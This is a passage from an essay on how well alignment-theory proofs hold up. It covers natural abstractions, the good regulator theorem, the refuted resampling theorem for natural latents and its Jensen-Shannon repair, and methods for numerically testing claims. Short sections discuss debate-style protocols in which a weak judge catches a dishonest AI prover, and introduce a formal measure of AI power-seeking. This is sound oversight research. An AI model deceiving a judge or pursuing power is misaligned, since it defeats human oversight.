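Lang was also one of the three critics who filled in Wentworth's sketches. In *Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Chan and Jenner, 2023), Lawrence Chan proved the Telephone theorem for messages that are either discrete or absolutely continuous (roughly, that have a probability density). He showed that the players' beliefs converge in probability, meaning that the chance that they are noticeably far from their limit shrinks to zero.

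Some summaries of the theorem are stronger than the theorem itself. In a later update on his project, Wentworth wrote that information can survive perfectly only in quantities that are exactly equal between neighbours. But suppose the message is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and that the first player to repeat it makes a mistake one time in 100, the next one time in 1,000, the next one time in 10,000, and so on. Someone who hears the first repetition can be 99% sure of the original message. The next listener can be 98.90% sure, and later ones settle at about 98.89%. Most of the information survives for ever, yet no two neighbours are ever exactly equally sure. Wentworth's original post had a section on this point, but he left it out of the update.

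Lang and colleagues were unsure whether the beliefs also converge in a stronger sense, settling down in every run of the game except a set of runs with probability zero. A different proof shows that they do. Each player hears only the previous one, so someone who knows what one player heard can learn nothing more about the original from later players. Moving down the line is therefore like gradually forgetting, and by Lévy's downward theorem, a textbook result, the estimates of someone who gradually forgets settle down with probability 1. This proof also avoids an unstated assumption in Lang and colleagues' post, where the sketch of a proof subtracts one amount of information from another and so needs both to be finite. A second proof of the same conclusion is good evidence that the theorem is true.

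### The generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

The other theorem is about when a short summary can replace a large set of data. To estimate the average and spread of a normal distribution from a thousand measurements, a statistician needs only two totals, the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares. According to the classical Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, under certain conditions, such fixed-length summaries exist only for exponential families, which are distributions where the data affect estimates of the unknown quantities only through totals of this kind.

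The classical theorem requires the measurements to be independent and to follow the same distribution. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth drops both requirements. The measurements may influence each other as long as each directly affects only a few others, but some may then not fit the exponential form. If the summary contains D numbers and each measurement has at most k close neighbours, fewer than k² × D measurements do not fit. With two numbers and six neighbours, that means fewer than 72, which hardly matters among a million measurements.

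The theorem is false as Wentworth stated it. A commenter pointed out, and Wentworth agreed, that he had left out the condition that the range of possible data must not depend on the unknown quantity. Suppose a machine cuts rods to random lengths between zero and an unknown maximum, with every length equally likely. The length of the longest rod in a batch contains all the information the batch gives about the maximum, so the summary is a single number, but the distribution is not an exponential family.

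Another commenter asked what the length of a summary means, since anyone can pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. If such tricks were allowed, any set of data could be summarized in one number, and the theorem would be false again. Wentworth answered that he had assumed the functions were smooth, and that this assumption was hidden in a companion post.

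Lang's version of the theorem assumes that the factors of the probability distribution are always positive, which excludes the rods. It also covers Markov random fields, a case Wentworth had not written down but that followed easily from his method. Lang still had some technical conditions to clarify, so the generalized theorem is probably true in some precise form, but anyone who needs it for a guarantee would first need to know which form.

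### What the re-proofs left unsupported

The full proofs made the theorems' limits easier to see. Lang and colleagues pointed out that the theorems do not show that summaries at a distance are simple, although Wentworth had cited the Telephone theorem for a "relatively low-dimensional summary", meaning one that contains few numbers. If every player in a game of telephone perfectly repeats an entire encyclopaedia, the theorem holds and the summary is the encyclopaedia. Intuitions from physics had led Wentworth to treat exact constraints as though they implied short summaries, but he came to think that this implication arguably does not hold in general.

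He also agreed that the theorems don't account for how minds encode their concepts. In information theory, an encrypted book contains the same information as the original, even if nobody can decrypt it in practice. Two minds could therefore share all their concepts, in the sense of these theorems, and still be unable to understand each other.

Wentworth had two other definitions of a natural abstraction, and claimed that one of them covers everything in the other and in the Telephone theorem. Lang and colleagues found only rough arguments for this. In discussing one argument, they wrote that they weren't sure anyone could prove the claim.

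Wentworth rejected one criticism from Lang and colleagues, that his definitions depend on how someone divides up the world. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of a line or both to the right. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on. But a physicist can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two numbers may reveal nothing about each other. Wentworth thought that physics strongly favours one way of dividing things up, because particles interact locally. Lang and colleagues remained doubtful, since physicists use both descriptions. Checking the proofs would not settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the theorems.

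Proving the theorems again also cannot answer Soares's complaints about what they cover and assume. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, he added that the Telephone theorem's claim about infinite distance is not the limit of any sensible claim about finite distances.

Lang and Chan's re-proofs also started from reasonably detailed sketches by Wentworth, and the team confirmed their understanding with him in person and showed him a draft. A mistake in his general approach could therefore have survived. But they had to justify every step, and because they were writing a critique, they had good reason to report any mistake they found. Their work is therefore much stronger evidence than Appel's expansion of Kosoy's proof sketches, since Appel was Kosoy's co-author.

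### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Other authors have cited it more than a thousand times, in arguments about subjects including brains, the organisation of society and ethical superintelligence. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the theorem underpins several theories that the brain works by prediction, although it is "only proven in limited settings". The theorem appeals to AI safety researchers because, if any system that controls its environment well must contain a model of that environment, they can expect to find such models inside capable AI systems.

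The theorem itself is much weaker. Suppose a regulator controls the temperature of a greenhouse in weather that is either hot or cold. Opening a vent on a hot day or running a heater on a cold day makes the greenhouse mild, and doing the reverse makes it scorching or freezing. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. They show that the simplest good regulator always does the same thing in the same weather.

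The main step of the proof is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that, on hot days, the controller sometimes takes an action that makes the greenhouse mild and sometimes one that makes it scorching. If it always took the action leading to whichever outcome is already more common overall, the greenhouse's temperature would be more predictable. A good regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same weather. It may mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but a simpler regulator would use just one.

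The paper uses "model" to mean only a rule that assigns an action to each state of the system. A greenhouse controller's rule "vent if hot, heat if cold" is a model in this sense, but the controller doesn't need to represent how greenhouses work or predict tomorrow's weather. The word "every" is also too strong, because the result covers only the simplest good regulators. A regulator is "good" if it makes the outcome predictable. If the greenhouse has a furnace that makes it scorching in any weather, a controller that never turns the furnace off is a good regulator, and its rule counts as a model of the weather even though it ignores the weather.

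*Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main result "correct but trivial" and adds a stronger version. Its author did not bother to read Conant and Ashby's proof because it looked far too complicated. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the result "pretty neat". The two posts disagree about how interesting the theorem is, but neither treats it as false. As with the coherence theorems, people made the mistake of citing it for claims it does not support.

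The misunderstanding persisted despite more than a thousand citations, presumably because most researchers who cited the paper needed only the claim in its title. The paper was also hard to check. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, reported in 2016 that he had got stuck on its notation and had to guess what the theorem was. Checking the title's claim against real systems would have been a better test. A simple thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature without representing the weather or the walls, and researchers in artificial life have built many agents that seem to do their tasks without an internal model.

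### Repairs to the good regulator theorem

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) tries to prove something closer to the original paper's title. He first replaces predictability with expected utility and lets the regulator see only part of the system. The regulator's best action then depends only on the probability of each system state, given what it has seen. This version, which he calls "a little less silly", still describes only what the regulator does.

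His main repair adds a memory. Suppose someone studies the evidence about a system tonight and leaves a note. Tomorrow, a colleague who has only the note will receive one of many possible tasks and must choose the best action. If every difference in the probabilities inferred from the evidence would change the best action on at least one possible task, the note has to record all those probabilities. If the note also contains no unnecessary information, it records nothing else. It is reasonable to call such a note a model of the system.

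This theorem comes closer to justifying the original title, but it also assumes that the regulator is optimal, that its memory contains nothing superfluous, and that the tasks are varied enough. Trained neural networks satisfy these assumptions only approximately, if at all. One of the post's first readers, who admitted to being unable to evaluate the mathematics, still took the theorem to show that networks trained on complicated tasks will build internal models of their environments. That may well be true, but the theorem does not prove it. The theorem also leaves open how the memory encodes the probabilities, so an encrypted record of them would satisfy it too.

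Later authors have been more careful about this. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* states that the original theorem, Wentworth's less silly version and its own new version imply nothing about a regulator's internal structure. *The Algorithmic Regulator* treats the regulator and its world as a single computer program and examines how short a program could produce the same output. A short program rules out some possible worlds but does not, in general, prove that the regulator contains information about its world, so the paper makes only a probabilistic claim. None of these repairs proves the claim that people had been citing the 1970 paper for, that good regulators of every kind must contain a model.

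### A paper that avoids debate

A new paper can also respond to earlier theorems without testing them. *How to Avoid Debate*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has the same aim as the work on AI debate, but it rejects the premise that two equally capable systems are available and that one of them is truthful. It uses a single system, the prover, which must convince a weaker judge by answering questions.

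Computer scientists have studied single-prover protocols for decades. In AI safety, however, the computation may need to consult an oracle, meaning an outside source such as human judgment or the web, and the existing protocols do not work with oracles. The paper offers protocols for computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, and for oracles whose answers follow a simple algebraic pattern (a low-degree polynomial).

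Either condition might help a judge catch a dishonest prover. Suppose a prover can change the result only by falsifying more than 5% of the oracle's answers. A judge who checks 100 answers at random will then catch at least one false answer more than 99% of the time. Algebraic patterns help because a prover who falsifies one answer must falsify many others to preserve the pattern. For example, two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so checking a random point nearly always distinguishes them.

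The paper's abstract presents these results as extensions of single-prover theory and mentions debate only as the approach to avoid. It doesn't suggest that the proofs depend on a theorem about debate. If they don't, the paper's theorems could all be true even if every theorem about debate were false, so the paper adds no evidence that the debate proofs are correct. To count it as a check, a reader would first need to find a lemma that relies on one of those proofs.

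It does help judge whether the assumptions of debate are realistic. Irving had already acknowledged that the guarantee for prover-estimator debate fails if Alice is a stronger model than Bob. The complaint about truthfulness applies less well to that protocol, because Bob only estimates probabilities and, in the theorem, Alice's honesty follows from her incentives. The paper's own first condition also resembles the stability requirement that Barnes criticised, since an argument that fails if a single judgment is wrong satisfies neither.

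### Reuse within a small group

Ten papers by the same three people count as fewer than ten independent checks. An author who misunderstands a theorem will probably misunderstand it in the next paper too, and students and collaborators often learn the theorem from that author instead of from the proof. Suppose five researchers use a false theorem and each has a 30% chance of noticing the error. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 17%. If they all learned the theorem from the same talk and so share the same misunderstandings, the chance could be as high as 70%.

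In *The Lightcone Theorem*, Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) wrote that the Telephone theorem had been his "main foundation" for about a year and a half. For most of that time, nobody had published a full proof. Lang and colleagues, who believed their proof was the first, noted that Wentworth's mistake about low-dimensional summaries seemed common among other readers. His extensive use of the theorem shows only that he trusted it.

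Anyone can look for this problem by going through the works that cite a theorem. LessWrong lists twelve later posts and comments that link to *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*. At least four are by Wentworth, two are the critique by Lang and colleagues and its appendix, and two are copies of Soares's review. The other four include a list of research topics for pure mathematicians and two comments. Of the twelve, only the critique and its appendix lead to a full proof by outsiders. For a theorem with hundreds of citations, it is quicker to search for papers that weaken its assumptions or improve its bounds, and ask their authors whether they had to work through the original proof.

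## Numerical checks that agreed with a false theorem: natural latents in 2025

The resampling theorem passed a numerical check before Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood refuted it. In such a check, someone computes both sides of a claimed relation in particular small cases to see whether it holds there. Wentworth and Lorell, who believed they had proved the theorem, had a computer search for the worst case, and the worst it found was just inside the limit they expected.

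### What the theorem claimed

Suppose a house has a smoke alarm in the kitchen and another in the hall. A fire sets off both, but burnt toast sets off only the one in the kitchen. Each day there is a fire with small probability m, burnt toast with the same probability, and otherwise neither. Someone who can hear the hall alarm knows whether there is a fire, so they learn nothing more about fires from the kitchen alarm. For someone who can hear only the kitchen alarm, the chance of a fire when it sounds is 50%. But it seldom sounds, so on average the hall alarm would add little to what they know.

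Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, consider any two variables that carry nearly the same information about a third. Here X₁ is the hall alarm, X₂ is the kitchen alarm, and Λ is whether there is a fire. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- KL(P[X₁,X₂,Λ] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ|X₂]) ≤ ε
- KL(P[X₁,X₂,Λ] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ|X₁]) ≤ ε

The first KL divergence is the average amount of information that X₁ adds about Λ for someone who already knows X₂. The second is the same with X₁ and X₂ swapped. These two amounts are the errors of Λ.

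Now suppose a neighbour who can hear only the kitchen alarm keeps a diary. Whenever the alarm sounds, she tosses a coin and writes "fire" if it lands heads. Otherwise she writes "no fire". Her entry, Λ′, is a resampled version of Λ, redrawn with the right probabilities given X₂ and nothing else. The hall alarm adds nothing about the entry for someone who knows what the kitchen alarm did. According to the theorem, the kitchen alarm also adds little for someone who knows what the hall alarm did:

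- KL(P[X₁,X₂,Λ′] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ′|X₁]) ≤ 9ε

If m is 1%, the larger of the two original errors is 0.0139 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the new error is 0.0245 nats. The ratio is about 1.8, well below 9.

Wentworth and Lorell immediately used the theorem in what they believed was a proof of a further claim about natural latents, for which they had been offering a bounty. On 22 August 2025, the day after they published the theorem, they added a note to *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* saying that they had claimed the earlier bounty themselves.

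### The three steps of the proof

The proof first scales all the errors down. Suppose rain makes the diary unreadable on all but one day in a thousand, whatever happened that day. An unreadable entry carries no information, so each error shrinks to a thousandth of its original size, and the ratios between errors stay the same. If the theorem failed anywhere, it would therefore fail in some case where all the errors are tiny. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that they only needed to consider tiny errors.

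The second step replaces KL divergence with an approximation based on the Hellinger distance, which is easier to handle. KL divergence does not behave like a distance, because A can be close to B, and B close to C, while A is very far from C. But when two distributions P and Q are close enough, their KL divergence is approximately 2 × Σ(√P − √Q)², where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. This is twice the square of the Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities.

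The last step of the proof goes from P[Λ|X₂] to P[Λ|X₁,X₂], then to P[Λ|X₁], and finally to P[Λ′|X₁], and adds the three distances. By the assumptions, each of the first two distances is at most √(ε/2) on average. The third has the same bound because it compares averages of the distributions compared in the first, and averaging can't move them further apart. The total is therefore at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

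In an early comment, Gillen wrote that he was suspicious of the first step, which "feels like magic", but that everything else made sense to him. The first step is correct, and so is the geometry.

### What the search found

Wentworth and Lorell used a program to search for the distribution that made the new error as large as possible for a given sum of the two original errors. From a graph, they estimated by eye that the new error was at most about 4 times the sum. They believed they had proved that this ratio could not exceed 4.5, so the theorem looked true and close to the best possible. But the theorem implies a limit of 4.5 only if the two original errors are equal. If one of them is zero, it allows a ratio of up to 9. In the worst cases, one original error was five to ten times as large as the other. This suggested to them that the constant could be reduced from 9 to about 4, and they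 pointed out a step that a better proof might skip.

The graph also had a shape that the proof predicted. Scaling down any case produces smaller cases with the same ratio, so the curve of worst errors can never fall below a straight line from the origin to a point on the curve. The curve met this condition, but the condition follows entirely from the first step of the proof, which is correct, so the match is no evidence about the next step.

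The search had also turned up some cases that violated the theorem. In these cases, nearly all the probability was on a single outcome, and Wentworth and Lorell took them for rounding error. This was reasonable, because programs usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so adding a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. A calculation that depends on such a small probability can easily go wrong. But the numerical evidence agreed with the theorem only because Wentworth and Lorell had set these cases aside.

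### The counterexample

Gillen and Harwood had planned to try for the bounty as part of a project with Dovetail, a research group. Wentworth and Lorell's proof appeared just before Gillen and Harwood started, so they decided to work through it and improve the constant instead. According to their later account, *Small steps towards proving stochastic deterministic natural*, they found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days understanding and verifying it.

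The researchers found a counterexample before they found the flaw in the proof. They wanted numerical support for a smaller constant before trying to prove it, but their program kept returning cases that violated the theorem even with the original constant. One of them was "totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spent a full day looking for the error in his code. He recalled in the comments on the theorem that they had already worked through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step.

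They then repeated the calculation with sympy, a program that can keep as many digits as the user asks for, and still found the violation. In October 2025 they posted a counterexample in which the new error is more than 10 times the larger original error. Sympy also had a bug that occasionally lost digits, so they later switched to Mathematica. Wentworth and Lorell confirmed the counterexample and made it more extreme. With some probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹, they could make the ratio as large as they liked, so replacing 9 with a bigger number would not make the theorem true.

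The two smoke alarms show how this can happen. Suppose the toast burns and the neighbour's coin lands heads, so she writes "fire" although the hall alarm is silent. Given only that the hall alarm is silent, this entry has a probability of about m/2, since it requires burnt toast and then heads. Learning that the kitchen alarm sounded raises the probability to 1/2, a factor of 1/m. KL divergence weights the logarithm of that factor by the probability of such days, m/2, so they contribute (m/2) × ln(1/m) to the new error. The larger original error is only 2m × ln 2, or about 1.39m.

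The ratio therefore grows without bound, though very slowly, as fires and burnt toast become rarer. With the smaller terms included, it is 5.1 if m is one in a million, 10 if m is one in a trillion, and 75 if m is 10⁻⁹⁰. In this example, the limit of 9 holds until m falls below about one in 50 billion. A numerical search would not have refuted the theorem if it never reached such probabilities, or if the people running it distrusted the results when it did.

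The theorem also assumes that every combination of events has positive probability, but in this example the hall alarm never sounds alone. The example still works if we give the impossible combinations tiny probabilities, because we can make these small enough to change the errors as little as we like.

A natural latent must also satisfy a third condition, called mediation, which requires it to account for everything the parts have in common. In their search, Wentworth and Lorell had found that the new error was never much larger than the sum of all three original errors. The fire alarm example breaks this pattern too. Once someone knows whether there is a fire, the state of one alarm provides no further information about the other, so the mediation error is zero and adding it to the sum leaves the ratio unchanged. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample, with a ratio of 3.39.

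### Where the proof went wrong

The approximation in the second step works only if Q/P is close to 1 for each outcome. A small absolute difference between P and Q is not enough. The first step shrinks the probabilities of all the readable entries by the same factor, so it leaves their ratios unchanged. Each step is valid under its own conditions, but the first does not establish the condition that the second needs.

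The problem is visible in a case with two outcomes, based on one that Gillen gave in his comment. Let P(0) = zp and Q(0) = zq, with the remaining probability on outcome 1, and let z shrink towards zero. The exact KL divergence is

zp × ln(p/q) + (1 − zp) × ln((1 − zp)/(1 − zq)).

When z is small, the second term is close to −zp + zq, so the whole expression is close to z × [p ln(p/q) − p + q]. The approximation from the proof is close to z × 2(√p − √q)². Dividing one by the other cancels z and leaves

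[p ln(p/q) − p + q] / [2(√p − √q)²].

For p = 1 and q = 0.01, the numerator is 4.605 − 1 + 0.01 = 3.615 and the denominator is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, so the KL divergence is about 2.23 times its supposed approximation. The exact ratio is 2.19 at z = 0.1, and it approaches 2.23 rather than 1 as z shrinks.

Wentworth and Lorell at first objected that the neglected term is multiplied by P, so it still goes to zero as the probabilities shrink. It does, but the KL divergence goes to zero at the same rate, so the neglected term remains the same fraction of it. After examining the code and the algebra, they agreed that the approximation needs Q/P to be close to 1 and that their construction does not ensure this.

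The approximation is never more than about twice the true KL divergence, so the theorem's assumptions do imply that the distances in the third step are short. But the KL divergence can be any number of times larger than the approximation. If q is one in a million instead of 0.01, the KL divergence is 6.4 times the approximation. This undermines the end of the proof, which turns a short distance back into a small KL divergence.

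### Repairing the theorem

Soon after confirming the problem, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% sure it was a "fundamental and fatal flaw" for a big part of their theory. They posted their attempts to repair the theory in the comments as they worked.

One idea was to count only errors in predictions about what the agents observe, not about the latent itself. But redrawing the diary entry never changes what the alarms do, so by this standard every latent, however bad, would satisfy the two redundancy conditions perfectly. A commenter pointed this out, and they agreed that this version wouldn't work.

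They also conjectured, more generally, that if someone alters a distribution to fit one pattern exactly and then alters the result to fit another, the total error is at most a fixed multiple of the errors from doing each separately. A quick numerical test supported the special case they had started with, but Lorell then found a numerical counterexample to the most general version, and they gave that version up.

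After an evening working with a language model, they had a proof for the two redundancy conditions, with a multiple of just 1. The proof is short and uses no approximation, but it bounds a different quantity from the old theorem because it averages over the original outcomes, not the resampled ones. In the original distribution, burnt toast never coincides with a fire, so the case that caused the problem has no weight. In the alarm example, the total error by this measure is about 1.19m, within the permitted 1.39m. The result was therefore partial, but they hoped it would help to rescue the further claim.

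On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a full replacement, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average and then takes the mean of the two KL divergences:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

*Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) describes the divergence as symmetric and bounded. Because M is the average of P and Q, no outcome can be more than twice as likely under P or Q as under M, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2 nats, or one bit. This limits how much a rare outcome can increase the error. In the alarm example, the new error is about 0.9 times the larger original error whether m is 1% or 10⁻⁹⁰.

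The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is also a true distance, so Lorell could use the triangle inequality as in the old proof, but without an approximation. If the original redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂, resampling from X₁ gives a new redundancy error of at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². The new theorem gives a similar bound for mediation, which the old one did not cover. In the simplest version, no new error exceeds five times the sum of all three original errors.

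Lorell tested these bounds on systems of three binary variables, both by drawing distributions at random and by adjusting them step by step to look for a counterexample. Every test agreed with the theorem. A commenter had a language model write another search, which also found no counterexample, though the commenter admitted they had not read the code.

The old theorem had passed similar tests, so these would not justify much confidence on their own. The proof is better evidence because its main steps rely only on standard properties of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, such as the triangle inequality, and a reader who knows those properties can check the whole argument in about an hour. In one lemma Lorell wrote R where he meant S, but the slip is harmless.

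The replacement does not recover the original conclusion. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) derives a lower bound on KL divergence in terms of Jensen-Shannon divergence, so two distributions with a small KL divergence must also have a small Jensen-Shannon divergence. The reverse does not hold, as the alarms show, so Lorell's bound does not imply one for KL divergence.

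This matters because the rest of the theory uses KL divergence. The proofs in Wentworth and Lorell's main paper repeatedly split it into one amount for each variable and add the amounts up. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't be split this way because it is never more than one bit, while a hundred independent errors may total far more. A commenter on Lorell's post defended KL divergence as the principled choice because it measures how much worse predictions of the world are when they use the wrong distribution. Lorell called the Jensen-Shannon divergence somewhat ad hoc by comparison and was not sure whether to switch the whole theory to it.

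### The claim that depended on the theorem

Wentworth and Lorell had offered the bounty for a claim that connects two kinds of natural latent. A latent is stochastic if each part of a system reveals nearly as much about it as the whole system does, and deterministic if each part almost completely determines it. A coin's exact bias is closer to the stochastic kind. A thousand flips reveal nearly as much about it as two thousand, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly. Whether heads outnumbered tails in the first thousand flips is closer to the deterministic kind. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the next thousand flips has, on average, just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

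Deterministic latents give a cleaner theory, but requiring them might exclude many real cases. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that it would not, because any system with a stochastic natural latent also has a deterministic one that is nearly as good. Their proof altered the latent in a series of steps, each supposed to increase the error by only a small factor. One of those steps was resampling, so the proof fails without the resampling theorem.

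In the post announcing their main paper, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that this result let them use deterministic latents without losing generality. They later added a note to that post saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open. The main text of the original resampling post, however, presents the theorem as proved, and the refutation is in the comments, where a hurried reader could miss it.

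The version of the paper dated 5 September 2025 has no correction and needs none, because Wentworth and Lorell define natural latents as deterministic from the start and none of the paper's theorems uses resampling. Readers can still rely on its result about translating between two agents' concepts, but they can no longer assume that it also covers systems for which they have found only a stochastic latent.

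Gillen and Harwood then looked for a new proof of the claim, which they think is true. They report that when each variable had two values, the best deterministic latent they could find never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. With three values, the largest ratios were around 1.79, apart from a few that turned out to be failures of the search. They nearly have a proof for the simplest case, in which the two observed variables each take two equally likely values. The claim is true when the errors are exactly zero.

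They call this moderately strong evidence, which seems fair. Unlike the first search, theirs was run by people who had just seen a theorem fail at extreme probabilities and were trying hard to break this one. However, their most thorough results are for equally likely values, whereas the resampling theorem failed when some outcomes were very rare. They tried other probabilities without finding a worse ratio, but with more values per variable the search often got stuck before reaching the best latent.

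They have also proved some limits. Harwood explains in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two crude deterministic latents are always available. One is a constant, which works well if the two observed variables are nearly independent. The other is a copy of one of the variables, which works well if each nearly determines the other. Gillen and Harwood hoped to show that whenever both are bad, every stochastic latent is bad too, which would prove the claim.

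A commenter on their later post found that this approach fails in general. Suppose two strings of 20 random bits have the same first ten bits and are otherwise independent. A constant leaves ten bits of shared information unexplained, and a copy of one string contains ten bits that cannot be inferred from the other. But the ten shared bits form a natural latent with no error. Since this latent is deterministic, the example does not refute the claim, but a proof for larger systems will need latents other than constants and copies.

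## How to build a small example or numerical test that could expose an error

The search for violations of the resampling theorem missed the real ones because they involved probabilities so small that they looked like rounding errors. A checker can design a test to look for violations at such small probabilities from the start. This often takes only a few hours and doesn't require following the proof.

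Take the claim that, for any three probability distributions P, M and Q,

KL(P,Q) ≤ 4 × [KL(P,M) + KL(M,Q)].

In words, the claim is that if P is close to M and M is close to Q, then P can't be very far from Q. This is false. The argument for it is that a constant of 2 is enough for squared distances, and KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when the distributions are nearly equal, so 4 seems to leave a margin. This argument resembles the failed proof of the resampling theorem.

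### Cases to work out by hand

The checker should begin with the smallest case that isn't trivial. If only one outcome is possible, P, M and Q are identical and every divergence is zero, so the case tests nothing. With two outcomes, each distribution is a coin. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.1 in P, 0.01 in M and q in Q. Then

KL(P,Q) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/q) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/(1 − q)),

and the other two divergences have the same form. For q = 0.005, a pocket calculator gives KL(P,M) = 0.1445, KL(M,Q) = 0.0019 and KL(P,Q) = 0.2093. The last is 1.43 times the sum of the other two, so the claim passes easily. The checker now also has a known answer with which to test a program.

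The next cases to try are degenerate ones, where two distributions coincide or a probability is zero. If P and M are the same, the claim reduces to a number being at most four times itself, which is true. If q = 0, heads is impossible under Q but possible under P and M, so KL(P,Q) and KL(M,Q) are both infinite. Infinite values don't refute the claim, so the checker should compare how fast the two grow as q approaches zero. KL(P,Q) grows like 0.1 × ln(1/q) and KL(M,Q) like 0.01 × ln(1/q), while KL(P,M) stays fixed. The ratio therefore approaches 10, and the claim is false. If the chance of heads in M were 0.001, the ratio would approach 100, and it can be made as large as we like by lowering that chance further, so no larger constant would make the claim true.

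It also helps to remove an assumption and see whether the conclusion fails. The claim about KL divergence becomes true if we assume that no outcome is more than twice as likely under one of the distributions as under the other, because KL divergence then stays within 13% of a squared distance. Without this assumption, the coins with a tiny q violate the claim, so the assumption matters. If a conclusion still seems to hold without an assumption, the theorem may hold more generally than stated, but the checker should first make sure that the test covers the cases where the assumption would matter.

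### Searching for a violation

Most theorems are too complicated for anyone to find the dangerous limit by hand, so the checker needs a program. For the coins, it would find the following:

| q | KL(P,Q) | KL(P,M) + KL(M,Q) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.209 | 0.146 | 1.43 |
| 0.0001 | 0.596 | 0.181 | 3.30 |
| 0.00001 | 0.826 | 0.204 | 4.06 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.438 | 0.365 | 6.68 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 22.70 | 2.391 | 9.49 |

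The ratio exceeds 4 when q is below about one in 82,000. A program that picks q uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would therefore need about 82,000 tries on average to find a violation. With 10,000 tries, it would find none 89% of the time. Testing 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on would never find one, because the ratio is 2.3 at 0.001 and no higher at the later values.

Varying probabilities on a logarithmic scale fixes this, because the program then tries as many values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ as between 0.1 and 1. If it picks the exponent at random between −12 and 0, about 59% of its tries violate the claim.

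A program can also use each result to choose the next case. Starting from q = 0.005, it could repeatedly halve q, keeping each change that raises the ratio, and would refute the claim after nine halvings. With more variables, the search can get stuck at a case that is worse than those near it but not the worst overall, so the checker should run it from many starting points.

Rounding can also hide a violation. Suppose a program stores only the chance of tails and subtracts it from 1 to get the chance of heads, q. When q is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the subtraction gives zero, both sides of the claim become infinite, and their ratio is undefined. If the program skips undefined results, as many do, it will report no violation. The checker should store q directly, and repeat any apparent violation with exact fractions or with 50 and then 200 digits. A rounding error will usually change or disappear, whereas a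 real violation will stay the same.

Before trusting a search that finds no violations, the checker should run it on a claim known to be false. Replacing the 4 with a 1 gives a claim that already fails at q = 0.005. If the search misses that failure, the program probably contains a mistake. Finding it shows only that the search can detect easy violations. A harder test, with P and M as before, is the claim that KL(P,Q) is at most 20 times KL(P,M). This is false because the right-hand side is fixed at 2.89 while the left-hand side grows without limit, but it fails only when q is below about 10⁻¹⁴. A search that stops at q = 10⁻¹² will miss this failure, and would also miss any violation of the theorem that occurs only at similarly small q.

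Readers can learn almost nothing from "we checked it numerically", so anyone who publishes a passed test should state the range of probabilities it covered, how many digits of precision it used, which planted false claims it caught, and what happened to any cases the researchers set aside.

### What a passed test shows

The coin claim covers all distributions, so one counterexample refutes it. Passing tests can prove a universal claim only if there are finitely many cases and the program tries them all. How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how likely the test was to fail if the claim were false. A later section expresses this as a likelihood ratio.

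A single instance confirms a claim that something exists, but an unsuccessful search doesn't refute it. Many theorems combine an existence claim with a universal one. For example, the open claim about natural latents is that every system with a good stochastic latent also has a deterministic one that is nearly as good. A program can confirm this for a particular system by finding a suitable deterministic latent. Refuting the claim would require finding such a system and showing that every deterministic latent for it is bad, which is much more work than computing one ratio.

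Small cases are weak evidence about limits. Someone who stopped at q = 10⁻¹² might guess from the table that the ratio levels off at about 7, but it approaches 10 and is still half a unit short at q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Small cases are also weak evidence about large systems. Suppose that, according to a theorem, an error stays below 1 however many variables there are, but each variable actually adds 0.001. In tests with up to ten variables, the error will never exceed 0.01 and the theorem will look safe, although it fails with a thousand variables.

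Random sampling is the right test for claims about averages or about most cases. If a theorem says that a method fails in at most 1% of cases, 300 random cases without a failure are good evidence for it, because a method that failed more often would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. The cases have to come from the distribution the theorem is about, so random sampling doesn't work when an opponent chooses the inputs, as with OCB2.

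### Power on small grids

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as money or influence. Alex Turner and colleagues turned one version of it into mathematics by defining a measure they call POWER. An agent's POWER in a given state is, roughly, how much reward it could earn from there on, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

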